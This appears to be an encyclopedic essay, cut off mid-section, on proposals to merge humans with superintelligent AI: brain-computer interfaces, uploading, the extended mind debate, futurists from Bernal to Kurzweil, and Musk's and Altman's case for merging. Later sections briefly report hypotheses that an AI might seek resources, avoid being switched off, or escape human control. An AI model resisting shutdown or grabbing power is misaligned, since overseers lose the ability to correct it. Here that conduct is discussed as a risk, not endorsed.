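# Merging humans with superintelligent machines as a future for civilisation

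## What merging with machines can mean

Merging with machines is the idea that people will combine with artificial minds more capable than their own, so that human and machine think or decide as one system. Futurists, philosophers and heads of technology companies have proposed it as an alternative to futures in which such machines replace humanity or coexist with it. Some advocates mean a brain implant, others a computer copy of the whole brain, and others little more than daily use of a chatbot.

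A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's from 2014. The word usually refers to an artificial system, but it could also describe a human mind running on much faster hardware. High intelligence does not guarantee good aims. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so alignment is a separate problem from making an AI intelligent. An AI is aligned when its aims match what the people it serves want, or ought to want.

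Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the term in 1957, as the anthropologist Abou Farman recounts in *Transhumanism* (2022). Some transhumanists focus on changing the body through genetics and other enhancements. Others believe a mind is fundamentally information, so they expect and hope for uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer by copying or replacing the brain. The result would be one kind of posthuman, a being descended from humans, biologically or by design, whose capacities far exceed human ones.

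A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, covers implanted and head-worn devices that let people control computers or robots with brain signals.

### Five forms, from shallow to deep

A merger is any lasting combination of human and machine in which the two think or decide as one system. Authors also call it "the merge", "symbiosis", "synthesis" or "fusion", and use these words for at least five arrangements.

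Constant reliance on an AI is the shallowest proposed form of merger and needs no surgery. A person talks with the system throughout the day, hands over correspondence and planning, and in time lets it make decisions as well. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that the preconditions for AI to become part of its users' thinking already exist in scheduling, communication, preferences and knowledge. Whether such reliance counts as merger is disputed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Merge* that a merge could come through electrodes in the brain or through close friendship with a chatbot. A Truthdig article, *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, counters that people in intimate relationships with an AI have not merged with it. If the relationship is only a friendship, the article has the stronger argument, because two friends still make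 up their minds separately. Reliance could count as merger only if the person stopped reaching conclusions independently of the system.

Coupling through a BCI gives a person a more direct connection to a machine. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, places flexible electrode threads in the brain, and its software turns the activity that accompanies an intended movement into computer commands. More than 30 people had received the implant or otherwise taken part by November 2026, when US regulators cleared a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support a request for market approval, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. China already has an implant on sale, called NEO. Regulators approved it in March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation that July, according to China Daily's *BCI implant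 offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026). NEO's electrodes rest on the outer covering of the brain, and their signals drive a robotic glove for people who cannot grasp objects. Both devices send a person's decisions to a cursor or glove that does no thinking. Using an implant to command an AI agent by thought comes closer to a merger, but only if the person and the agent also make decisions together.

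Replacing parts of the brain goes further, since a machine then does work that living tissue used to do. Neuroprosthetics is a modest start. LIMSWiki's *Brain–computer interface* defines it as the use of artificial devices to replace the function of impaired nervous systems or organs. A familiar success is the cochlear implant, which does the work of part of the ear. Advocates of merger imagine similar devices for memory or reasoning.

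Uploading removes the biological side altogether. A person's memories, habits of thought and aims would run as software, which engineers could speed up, copy or connect directly to other programs. An upload on its own is still a human mind. It merges with a superintelligence when someone connects it to one or expands it until it is superintelligent itself. Whether the upload is the same person as the original depends on one's theory of personal identity.

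The deepest form of merging joins many minds, so that several people share thoughts or decisions through machines. GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026) lists direct brain-to-brain communication as a possible capability of future implants. Like a telephone call, such communication would not by itself join the minds. Minds begin to join when the participants can no longer tell which of them reached a decision. At that point the boundary between persons breaks down, along with the boundary between person and machine.

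These forms are ordered by how much each would change what now makes someone a separate, biological thinker. People would not have to pass through them in that order, and an uploaded person might have less to do with any AI than an office worker who consults one every few minutes.

### Three questions to ask of any proposal

"Merging" can refer to many different arrangements, so it helps to compare proposals by how much information passes between person and machine, where decisions are made, and whether the person can later separate from the machine unchanged.

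A person and a machine can exchange as little information as typed sentences carry or, if the person's mind has been uploaded, as much as one program can pass to another. Implants do not yet come close to the upper end of this range. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe devices that reach so few neurons that the activity they record or stimulate will remain small compared with the brain's own signals.

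A person may make a decision and leave the machine to carry it out, or may accept a decision the machine has made. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the word "midtended" for cases in between. For example, someone who begins a sentence, takes an AI's continuation, changes half of it and lets the result suggest the next point would find it hard to say whose idea the paragraph was.

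A person who disconnects from a machine loses what the two could do together, as happens with any tool. The person may also have lost an ability that they had before merging. Hernández-Orallo and Vold call AI systems that carry this risk "AI extenders". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adopts their term and lists the dangers as atrophy of the extended ability, dependency, and manipulation through the extender.

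| Form | What passes between the sides | Where decisions form | Can the person leave unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and delegation | Words, images, whole tasks | In the person, in the AI or in the exchange | At any time, unless skills have withered |
| BCI | Neural signals, today mostly commands for movement | Today in the person; with an AI on the line, possibly in both | Perhaps, though an implant needs surgery and the brain may have adapted |
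| Replacement of brain parts | Whatever the old tissue exchanged with the rest of the brain | In brain and device together | Only if something can take the device's place |
| Uploading | Anything that software can exchange | In software | No, if the procedure destroys the brain |
| Joined minds | Thoughts or decisions of several people | In the group | Doubtful once memories and aims have mixed |

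### The extended mind

What merging means depends heavily on the words "as one system". The best-known account of when a person and an object form one system comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They start with Tetris, the computer game in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If a neural implant did the turning instead, Clark and Chalmers think this would plainly count as cognition, and they ask what justifies treating the button differently when the computation has the same structure and only its location has changed.

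In philosophy, the parity principle holds that if part of the world works as a process we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. In such cases the person and the object form a "coupled system", in which each acts on the other, both jointly govern behaviour, and removing the object lowers competence just as removing part of the brain would.

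Clark and Chalmers then move from processes to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the information plays the same part in guiding what each of them does. Four features make Otto's case clear: he rarely acts on such matters without the notebook, he can easily access its contents, he automatically endorses what he reads, and he wrote the information down because he had consciously endorsed it earlier. Clark and Chalmers consider the fourth feature debatable.

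They also deny that Otto's slow access to his notebook counts against treating its contents as his beliefs, since a woman whose biological memory was poorly linked to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. If they are right, the speed of a connection does not by itself decide whether two things make up one mind, and a faster implant is not automatically a deeper merger.

The standard objection is that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They think Clark is committed to answering that it was coupled to the mathematician, and they call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. The neurons that lead into a muscle act on it without being part of it, and a notebook may likewise serve a memory without being part of it. For Adams and Aizawa, whether something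 is cognition depends on the kind of process involved. They propose that cognition requires "non-derived content", that is, states whose meaning does not come from a social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people have agreed on how to write addresses.

This argument works well against pencils but less well against AI. Adams and Aizawa argue partly from capacities: brains handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, and the consumer electronics of their day did not, so they concluded that brains process information differently. Machines now do all of these things. One can still hold that a language model's words get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text, but that claim is disputed and needs its own argument. Adams and Aizawa also present their view as an empirical claim about existing brains and tools, so a future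 implant that worked like brain tissue could count as part of the mind on their view. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends the extended mind against their criticisms.

### Tools, neighbours and successors

*Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026), a paper on education, distinguishes tools, which operate on the objects of thought, from "cognitive partners", which take part in the process of thinking. A person using a calculator decides what to compute and what the result means, whereas a person working with an AI partner adapts their way of thinking to it, builds on its contributions and shapes its output through their directions. The distinction is useful, but Clark and Chalmers would reject it in this form because they count the pen and paper used in long multiplication as part of the thinking. According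 to Farman, transhumanists present human-machine hybrids both as one more step in a long history of tool use and as a radical break with human history.

Humans living beside machines differ from humans merged with them in who makes the decisions. Side by side, the two may trade and depend heavily on each other, as countries do, but each keeps its own aims and makes its own decisions. In a future of replacement, machines make the decisions without human input, whether people have died out or live on in comfort. A merger could turn into replacement with no obvious moment of change. If the machine part of a joined system keeps growing while the human part stays the same, the human share in its decisions may shrink towards nothing.

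### Trying the definition on three cases

A smartphone and its user form a lasting combination, but whether they think as one system depends on the function. Someone who automatically dials a friend's number from the phone's memory closely resembles Otto with his notebook. Someone reading search results does not. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail their conditions unless its user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting, though they allowed that certain files on a computer might pass. Influencing a reader's mood is not enough to make a news feed qualify, since advertising can also do that without merging with the person who sees it.

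Otto counts as merged with a machine if one accepts the extended mind and calls a notebook a machine. But the notebook forms no judgements, and it cannot outgrow Otto or pursue its own aims. His case supports the claim that a mind can extend beyond the skull, but it gives little reason to expect that extending one into a superintelligence would be as harmless.

A chess player can work with an engine, a program that calculates and ranks moves and outplays any human. If the player forms a plan, tests it on the engine and revises it based on the result, both contribute to the decisions, and over a career of such games the pair would come close to being one system. If the player instead copies the engine's first choice every time, the coupling is closer by the test of automatic endorsement, but the player does nothing except move the pieces, so this is replacement rather than merging.

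Otto's conditions cause trouble when they are applied to a machine that makes judgements. Otto can trust his notebook blindly because he vetted each entry when he wrote it, but the chess player never vetted the engine's move. This vetting is the fourth feature, on which Clark and Chalmers did not insist, and it matters a good deal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reaches the related conclusion that teams of humans and AI fail mainly when people endorse a language model's output automatically, so a person who uses a model well consults it and does not, in the classical sense, extend their mind into it.

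### Where the definition gives no answer

Many cases fall between the player who consults and the player who copies. A worker may accept most of an assistant's suggestions and be able to justify about half of them. A patient's implant may come with software that guesses the word the patient was about to choose. Clark and Chalmers accept that there may be no fact about whether a belief is present in intermediate cases. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats the spread of thinking between people and objects as a matter of degree throughout.

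*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* looks for a threshold instead. It argues that an AI goes from modelling a user's thinking to being part of it when the AI and the user adapt to each other, the AI performs an equivalent function, and the two are causally coupled. Anyone who disagrees must either reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, or name a testable ingredient that is still missing. Adams and Aizawa's non-derived content is a candidate, though it is unclear how to test a machine for it. Merging seems better described in degrees than by a threshold for the whole person, since a phone user can be close to merged for telephone numbers but far from it for news.

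This vagueness makes it easy to slip from one claim to another. People who cite phones as evidence that the merger has already begun are using the word loosely. The claim that merging will keep people in charge of a superintelligence, or carry humanity into the future, requires a stricter sense, in which human judgement still shapes what the joined system does. The plentiful evidence for the loose claim provides almost no support for the strict one.

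Where we draw the boundary of the mind also affects people's rights. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally significant as interfering with the person, and *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* applies their thesis to the protection of the mind. If an AI assistant is part of its user's mind, a company that rewrites or withdraws the assistant also alters the user.

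## How futurists have pictured a merged civilisation

Detailed pictures of people combining with machines go back to at least 1929, before anyone had built an electronic computer. These pictures differ on what joins to what, who makes the decisions afterwards, and what happens to people who cannot or will not merge.

### Bernal's mechanised brains

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal complained that a civilised worker's limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in food, while the brain does the work that matters. To introduce his remedy, he imagined an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck in an accident and has to choose between losing his body and losing his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on fresh blood and, since nerve impulses are electrical, connect his nerves to apparatus that sends and receives messages.

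Bernal thought that if people could bear to live as brains outside their bodies, the operation to remove the brain could become the usual end to an ordinary life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in their natural bodies, free for "dancing, poetry and love-making", and then go through surgery and a long retraining. They would emerge as brains in short cylinders, with artificial organs to feed them and whatever eyes, arms or instruments a task needed. They could operate much of this equipment remotely and take turns using it.

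A surgeon who can connect a nerve to a circuit can also connect it, through the circuit, to another person's brain. Bernal expected such links to become permanent, until several brains worked as one compound mind with common memories and feelings. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its cells would connect more densely with one another than with cells in the other brains. New members would replace old ones as they died, so the compound mind could live indefinitely. Bernal expected the members to divide the labour and to differ in rank, with some minds responsible for keeping others working properly.

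Bernal pictured people merging with one another through machines, not with an artificial mind. The machinery supports and connects human brains, and synthetic material takes over functions such as memory only at a late stage.

Bernal expected that people who had already been transformed would soon control the medical profession that performed the operations. Scientific advisory bodies would gain real sovereignty. The transformed class might make up ten per cent of the world's population. Everyone else would have peace and plenty, while their rulers used psychology to keep them in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, they would be unable to do anything about it. In one ending, the transformed reduce the rest of humanity until it is too small to inconvenience them. In another, they leave for space and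 manage the Earth as a "human zoo" whose inhabitants do not realise they are in one.

Bernal gave a scheme like this about an even chance. He saw two obstacles to a division of the species: science must recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel loyal to humanity. He expected both to weaken. He also admitted, in the chapter on psychology, that imagining the bodily changes had filled him with distaste, and he thought public revulsion against machines could still stop the development. His case for government by scientists relied on the rising status of experts in the 1920s and on hopes for the Soviet state that were not fulfilled. Even without these supports, whoever controls the surgery decides who may join the ruling class.

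### Partnership and amplification

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) compared a partnership between people and electronic computers to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other for reproduction and food. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was the only subject, and he hoped, without much confidence, that he was not typical. A computer that did such clerical work while conversing with its users, and divided its time among many of them, would free them to think.

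In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. The machine tests models, retrieves information and suggests courses of action. In many operations the two contributions would blend so completely that an analyst could hardly separate them. This is a merger in the sense that people and machines think together, without implants.

Licklider expected the symbiosis between people and computers to be temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but in the distant future machines would dominate thinking by themselves. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, adding that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected this period to be the most creative in human history. He also described how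 a partnership can go wrong, as in the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, where the remaining human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate and helped the machines more than the machines helped them. A chess player who copies an engine's moves is in much the same position. Licklider had little reason to worry about unmerged people, since his own users could leave the computer and go home at the end of the day.

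Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that closely coupling humans with computers could itself produce a superintelligence. His essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that progress would then run beyond human control, an event he called the Singularity. This intelligence could come from AI or from "intelligence amplification", in which networks and interfaces become so intimate that their users count as superhuman. Vinge thought amplification would probably be much easier, because the human brain already solves the hardest design problems and engineers need only build on it.

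Vinge's first steps were modest: teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, decision aids that take guidance from their users as well as give it, and artificial limbs wired to nerves. A fast link into the brain is much harder, because a dense grid of receivers does little good in a brain that grew up without one. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could develop around a connection to simulated neural structures.

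Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was the safer approach, but he did not. He warned that amplified individuals would make "a rather sinister elite" because humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, and that a mind built from nothing might be kinder. In the best future he could imagine, humans become their own successors and treat the unaltered well, perhaps giving them the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. This resembles Bernal's zoo, where the unmerged are also comfortable because someone more intelligent maintains an illusion for them. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that period remain.

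### Minds moved into machines

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, considered the brain itself the handicap. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), describes how to leave it behind. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The surgeon maps the top few millimetres and writes a program that reproduces the signals this tissue sends. The patient can press a button to switch from the tissue to the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and moves down a layer. In the end the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the program wakes up in a new one. Philosophers disagree about whether the patient would have survived.

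Moravec based his dates on a calculation about the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, which makes a billion instructions per second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. As a compromise, he multiplied by 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions per second. Computing power per dollar had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. Supercomputers passed ten trillion operations per second soon after 2000, but none could think like a person. Moravec knew that software was a separate problem, and so far it has proved the harder one.

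Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes another procedure, which comes closer to merging. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and connect the ends to a computer. At first the computer only passes messages along and monitors them. It then learns to think like the two halves and begins to insert messages of its own, and the person has no obvious way to tell which thoughts started in the machine. As the brain ages, the computer takes over lost functions until only the computer is left.

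Transferred minds could run a thousand times faster, copy themselves and exchange memories. Others would always have better skills to offer, and Moravec considered the incentive to adopt them overwhelming. In the long run people would remember mostly other people's experiences, and individuals would give way to "larger, communal egos". This would happen without anyone deciding that it should, through exchanges that each benefited the person who made them.

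Moravec saw no lasting place for humans who stay as they are. *Mind Children* describes a "postbiological" world in which machines have usurped the human race. When previewing a later book, Moravec explained that this alarmed him less than it did others because he considered the machines humanity's children. According to an archive of predictions at Elon University, he told *Wired* magazine in 1995 that progress, like evolution, is "inflicted on people". Transferring their minds to machines would therefore let individuals escape the fate he expected for the species. The idea still has admirers. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, recounts a single anecdote, paraphrased by a guest, about a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about procreating biologically.

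The economist Robin Hanson starts from nearly the same technology in *The Age of Em* (2016) but describes a society in which nobody merges. "Em" is short for emulation, his word for an upload. Because employers can copy a good worker cheaply, competition pushes wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em, and copies of a small number of very productive people do most of the work. Biological humans retire and live on their investments, so their safety depends on the ems continuing to respect property. *Pattern Identity*, an essay on uploading, quotes a 1994 passage in which Hanson was already fitting billions of uploads into one high-rise building, some of them under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day.

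Hanson and Moravec disagree mainly about how well engineers will understand the minds they copy. Blending two people's memories requires knowing how each brain stores them, and Moravec assumes engineers will know this. Hanson assumes people will be able to copy a brain long before they can usefully edit one. If Hanson is right, uploading would at first produce a crowded labour market, and joined minds would come later.

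### Society as a single organism

Gregory Stock began with the whole civilisation, whereas Bernal, Vinge and Moravec begin with an individual and work up to it. Publishers Weekly's *Metaman* summarises his 1993 book as arguing that trade, travel and communications are tying humans and intelligent machines into a planetary superorganism, which Stock called Metaman. The comparison is with the origin of animals, with people as the cells. *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, Moravec's review of the book, explains that half a billion years ago some single-celled creatures passed irreversibly from loose association into tight, specialised interdependence, and new kinds of beings emerged with lifetimes and abilities far beyond those of their cells.

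This merger requires no surgery and is already well advanced. Almost everyone is part of it, since using a telephone or buying imported food is enough to take part. Stock held that Metaman's behaviour is the total of all individual actions, but that its long-term directions unfold "largely beyond individual control". Everyone therefore contributes to decisions that no individual makes. The analogy with an animal is weakest here, because an animal's cells carry nearly the same genes and seldom gain by fighting one another, whereas states and companies often do. The people of Yugoslavia, a closely connected modern society, were fighting one another in the year the book came out.

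Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, describes two converging trends in *What is the age of conscious-technology?* (2015), written for the World Economic Forum. In the first, humans take so much technology into their bodies that they become cyborgs, with brains connected directly to AI networks. In the second, buildings and cities become so responsive that they seem conscious. Eventually, in Glenn's account, people experience their own minds and their surroundings as a continuum. He also wants the attitudes of mystics to merge with the methods of technocrats, and suggests that a shared story about consciousness and technology could hold a global civilisation together.

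Glenn pays more attention to danger than Stock does. He warns that an AI that rewrites its own code could evolve out of control, attackers could hack connected minds, and a single person with enhanced abilities could build a weapon of mass destruction. He asks what structures could prevent such attacks but doesn't answer. Any effective answer would seem to involve close surveillance of a great many augmented people. He expects "collective intelligence systems" to improve government but doesn't say who would run them or whose view would prevail in a disagreement. His "humans" all become cyborgs, and he doesn't mention people who decline.

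### Kurzweil's brain in the cloud

The best-known picture of merging today comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and a researcher at Google. He imagines people keeping their brains and extending the neocortex, the outer layer that handles language and abstract thought. He describes the neocortex as some 300 million pattern recognisers, which he considers too few. In an interview for Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he predicted that in the 2030s computerised devices the size of blood cells would enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to remote computers in the cloud. Additional neocortex would run there, and the person would think with both the biological and the added parts.

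Kurzweil expects merged minds to think differently as well as faster. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he says our ancestors became human the last time they gained more neocortex, two million years ago, and he thinks the next leap in abstraction will be similar. According to Miles's *Ray Kurzweil*, he also told an audience at Singularity University that people with connected brains will be funnier, sexier and better at expressing love.

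Kurzweil's timetable has AI reaching human level in 2029 and the Singularity arriving in 2045. Vinge used that word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence in any form, but Kurzweil uses it for the merger itself. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when his previous book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near*, appeared in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen or seventeen months.

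AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in the 2005 book, finds that the 2045 date rests largely on extrapolating hardware trends, combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. The progress in computers is impressive, and cheap computing helps to build an artificial neocortex, but it gives little indication of when anyone will be able to connect one safely to millions of living neurons.

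Kurzweil keeps both dates in the 2024 book and writes that "we have kept on schedule". The main novelty is that he can now point to language models that write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into computer code, where in 2005 he had to argue from curves. The size of the gain he promises varies. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that merging will multiply our intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In the 2024 book the added computing power is "millions of times" what biology provides, and in a TED talk reported by NAB Amplify, a site for the broadcasting industry, intelligence expands a millionfold. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so they are not much use as measurements. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil still lives in utopia*, a review of the 2024 book, objects that he gives the perils of AI only some 20 pages and overlooks how often technologies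 run into dead ends.

### The predictions that have come due

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil attached dates to many forecasts, some of which can now be checked. He expected computers to be the size of a tablet or smaller by 2009, and smartphones had made that true. He expected computers to be largely invisible by 2019 and to project images straight into the eye, but people were still using screens. He also expected reports by 2019 of machines passing non-rigorous versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a human through written conversation. Such reports did appear, and language models have since passed short versions of the test. He expected life expectancy to exceed one hundred by 2019, but the world average that year was about 73.

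*Machines of Loving Grace* notes that Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010, while some independent estimates were much lower. The few examples here cannot settle that dispute, but in them he did well on what computers would be able to do and badly on how they would enter people's eyes and change their bodies. A merger depends on both. The strong form of his 2029 forecast, an AI that can do everything any human can, has three years left to come true and looks far less outlandish than it did in 1999.

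The brain link is further behind. In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old brain-computer interface company in Palo Alto (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Subsense wants to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, without surgery. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the announcement Kurzweil said that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain, and that external devices slow people's access to AI.

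Subsense has raised $27 million and is testing parts of the system, partly on mice. The cap it showed was a non-working mock-up. According to Oreskovic, the technology is years from being available, if it ever leaves the laboratory, and the company plans medical uses before a consumer product. Even a complete success would fall short of the 2013 prediction of intelligent computers in the bloodstream, because the particles depend on a headset. Connections to the cloud in the late 2030s remain possible, but Subsense's work so far is weak evidence for them.

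Kurzweil's timetable also has a gap. He expects AI to pass human intelligence by the end of this decade, but he expects the link to the brain in the 2030s at the earliest. He writes that people will enhance their cognition quickly enough to adapt. On his dates, though, people would live alongside superior machines for some years before they could merge with them, and those years could become decades if the link is late. Musk and Altman have cited a similar worry as a reason to hurry.

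### Who would decide

Only Bernal names a ruling group and explains how it would take power. Licklider is just as clear about who would decide, but he expects that arrangement to end. Hanson leaves decisions to markets and property law, so biological humans would at least know what their safety depended on. In Moravec's and Stock's futures, millions of separate choices set the direction, and neither writer describes an institution that could change it. Vinge fears an elite but offers no way to restrain it.

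Glenn and Kurzweil mostly write "we", which covers people who merge, people who refuse and the companies that run the equipment, though these groups could want very different things. A person whose extra neocortex runs in a data centre depends on whoever operates it, but Kurzweil doesn't mention the operator when he describes the link. Unmerged people fare poorly in all these accounts. Where they survive, they may be well fed, kindly treated or even rich, but none of these writers gives them a say in what merged people do next.

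Futurists give even less attention to which part of the merged system would be in control. If the cloud supplies millions of times the brain's computing power, the brain contributes less than a millionth of the total. The brain might still be in command, as a small group of officers can command an army, but officers rely on ranks, laws and training. Kurzweil's figures for computing power do not show what would give a brain similar authority over its far larger extension.

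## The argument that people must merge to keep up with AI

Most writers who pictured a merged civilisation hoped for it or predicted it. Elon Musk and Sam Altman argue that people need to merge with machines, and each has co-founded a company to link brains to computers.

Musk made the case in June 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology industry event in California. The South China Morning Post (2016) reported his warning that people will fall so far behind AI that it will treat them like pets. He said he did not love the idea of being a house cat and proposed a "neural lace", essentially a wireless link between brain and computer. In ScienceAlert's *Elon Musk says we're going to need brain implants*, he describes the lace as a third, digital layer of the mind that would work with the cortex as the cortex already works with the limbic system, older brain structures involved in emotion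 and appetite.

Musk gave his fullest account of the argument to the writer Tim Urban for the 2017 Wait But Why article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. He feared both an AI that nobody can control and a small group that monopolises AI. He hoped to prevent both by offering an AI extension to everyone who wants one, so that billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future together. Urban explains that if everyone is Superman, any one Superman finds it harder to do great harm. That holds only if defence is about as easy as attack, because everyone is still in danger if one person can destroy the planet before the others react.

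In *The Merge*, published the same year, Altman warned that humanity might turn out to be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Neither man sets out his argument in steps, but their remarks combine into five premises:

1. Someone will build superhuman AI, whatever anyone else prefers.
2. Two kinds of mind that both want to dominate will come into conflict.
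3. People who stay separate from AI will lose.
4. Merging turns the two sides into one.
5. People can merge in time.

If all five are true, people have a strong reason to merge and to do so quickly. Readers can judge the rest of the argument without settling whether merging would unite the two sides and so make a superintelligence safe.

### Can anyone stop superhuman AI?

Altman thinks AI "probably cannot be stopped" because he believes science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. Musk came to the same view reluctantly. In 2015 he told Urban that people shouldn't build superintelligent AI at all. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly made no impact, so he would have to help develop it in a good way.

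The AI policy writer Dean Ball gives a more practical reason in an early 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that anyone can copy software endlessly for free, so to enforce a hard limit on AI, governments would have to be ready to use violence anywhere in the world, or else destroy every AI data centre or place it under a global institution. Ball expects people to "roll the dice" instead, at least for now.

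Altman's principle is too strong as stated. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and physics presumably allows human cloning, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. However, cloning people offers little profit or military advantage, while AI offers a great deal of both, so the comparison shows only that a technology won't necessarily be developed just because physics allows it.

A bigger weakness is the word "eventually". If superhuman AI is certain to arrive but could take ten years or eighty, people have some choice about what they do first. Musk assumes as much when he says he doesn't want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of a merged brain-computer interface, since that wish makes sense only if someone can influence which comes first.

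The heads of the leading AI companies now openly discuss the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for companies to slow, but not pause, the release of their most advanced models. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the proposal "worth considering", according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By December 2026 Amodei had published a second essay on the subject, with a five-part plan for legislation, as Zvi reports in *AI #197*. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

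So far these are mostly proposals, and the incentives still favour speed. Altman and Pachocki themselves plan for OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, and they expect AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Someone will probably build superhuman AI. But it is odd for people who run the companies building it to say this will happen whatever anyone prefers, since their own preferences affect when it arrives.

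### Different minds or different aims

Altman argues that two species will fight if both want something only one can have, and he thinks humans and AI will both want to be the dominant species. The conclusion follows from these premises, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI will want to dominate. Humans want status and territory partly because they descend from animals that competed for them. An AI has no such ancestry, though it may pick up similar habits from human writing or from the way its developers train it.

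Being different in kind is neither necessary nor sufficient for conflict. People have fought their worst wars against other people. People and dogs are different species and mostly get along, because what a dog wants seldom threatens what its owner wants. Conflict arises when two parties, whether or not they are the same kind of thing, have aims that cannot both be met.

Musk conflates the two ideas. He told Urban that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on people, and then asked how anyone could ensure that separate, vastly more intelligent AIs don't have "optimization functions" contrary to humanity's interests. An optimization function is the measure a system tries to maximize or minimize, so his question is about an AI's aims, and an AI could be utterly alien and still aim at human welfare.

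A better argument for expecting conflict between people and AI does not assume that an AI would want to dominate. Urban points out that people do much of their damage to other animals without hatred, because the animals are in the way. Bostrom has argued more generally that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. If he is right, an AI could take what people need even if it had no goal of ruling them.

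This supports the fear behind the premise, but if the danger comes from incompatible aims, the direct solution is to give AI compatible ones. Merging helps only if it does that, and people would not need to merge for safety if a separate AI already had good aims. Altman says that everyone should want "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being, but team members can do that without merging.

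### What people would lose by staying separate

"Keeping up" can mean surviving, earning a living or having a say in what happens, and the case for merging differs for each.

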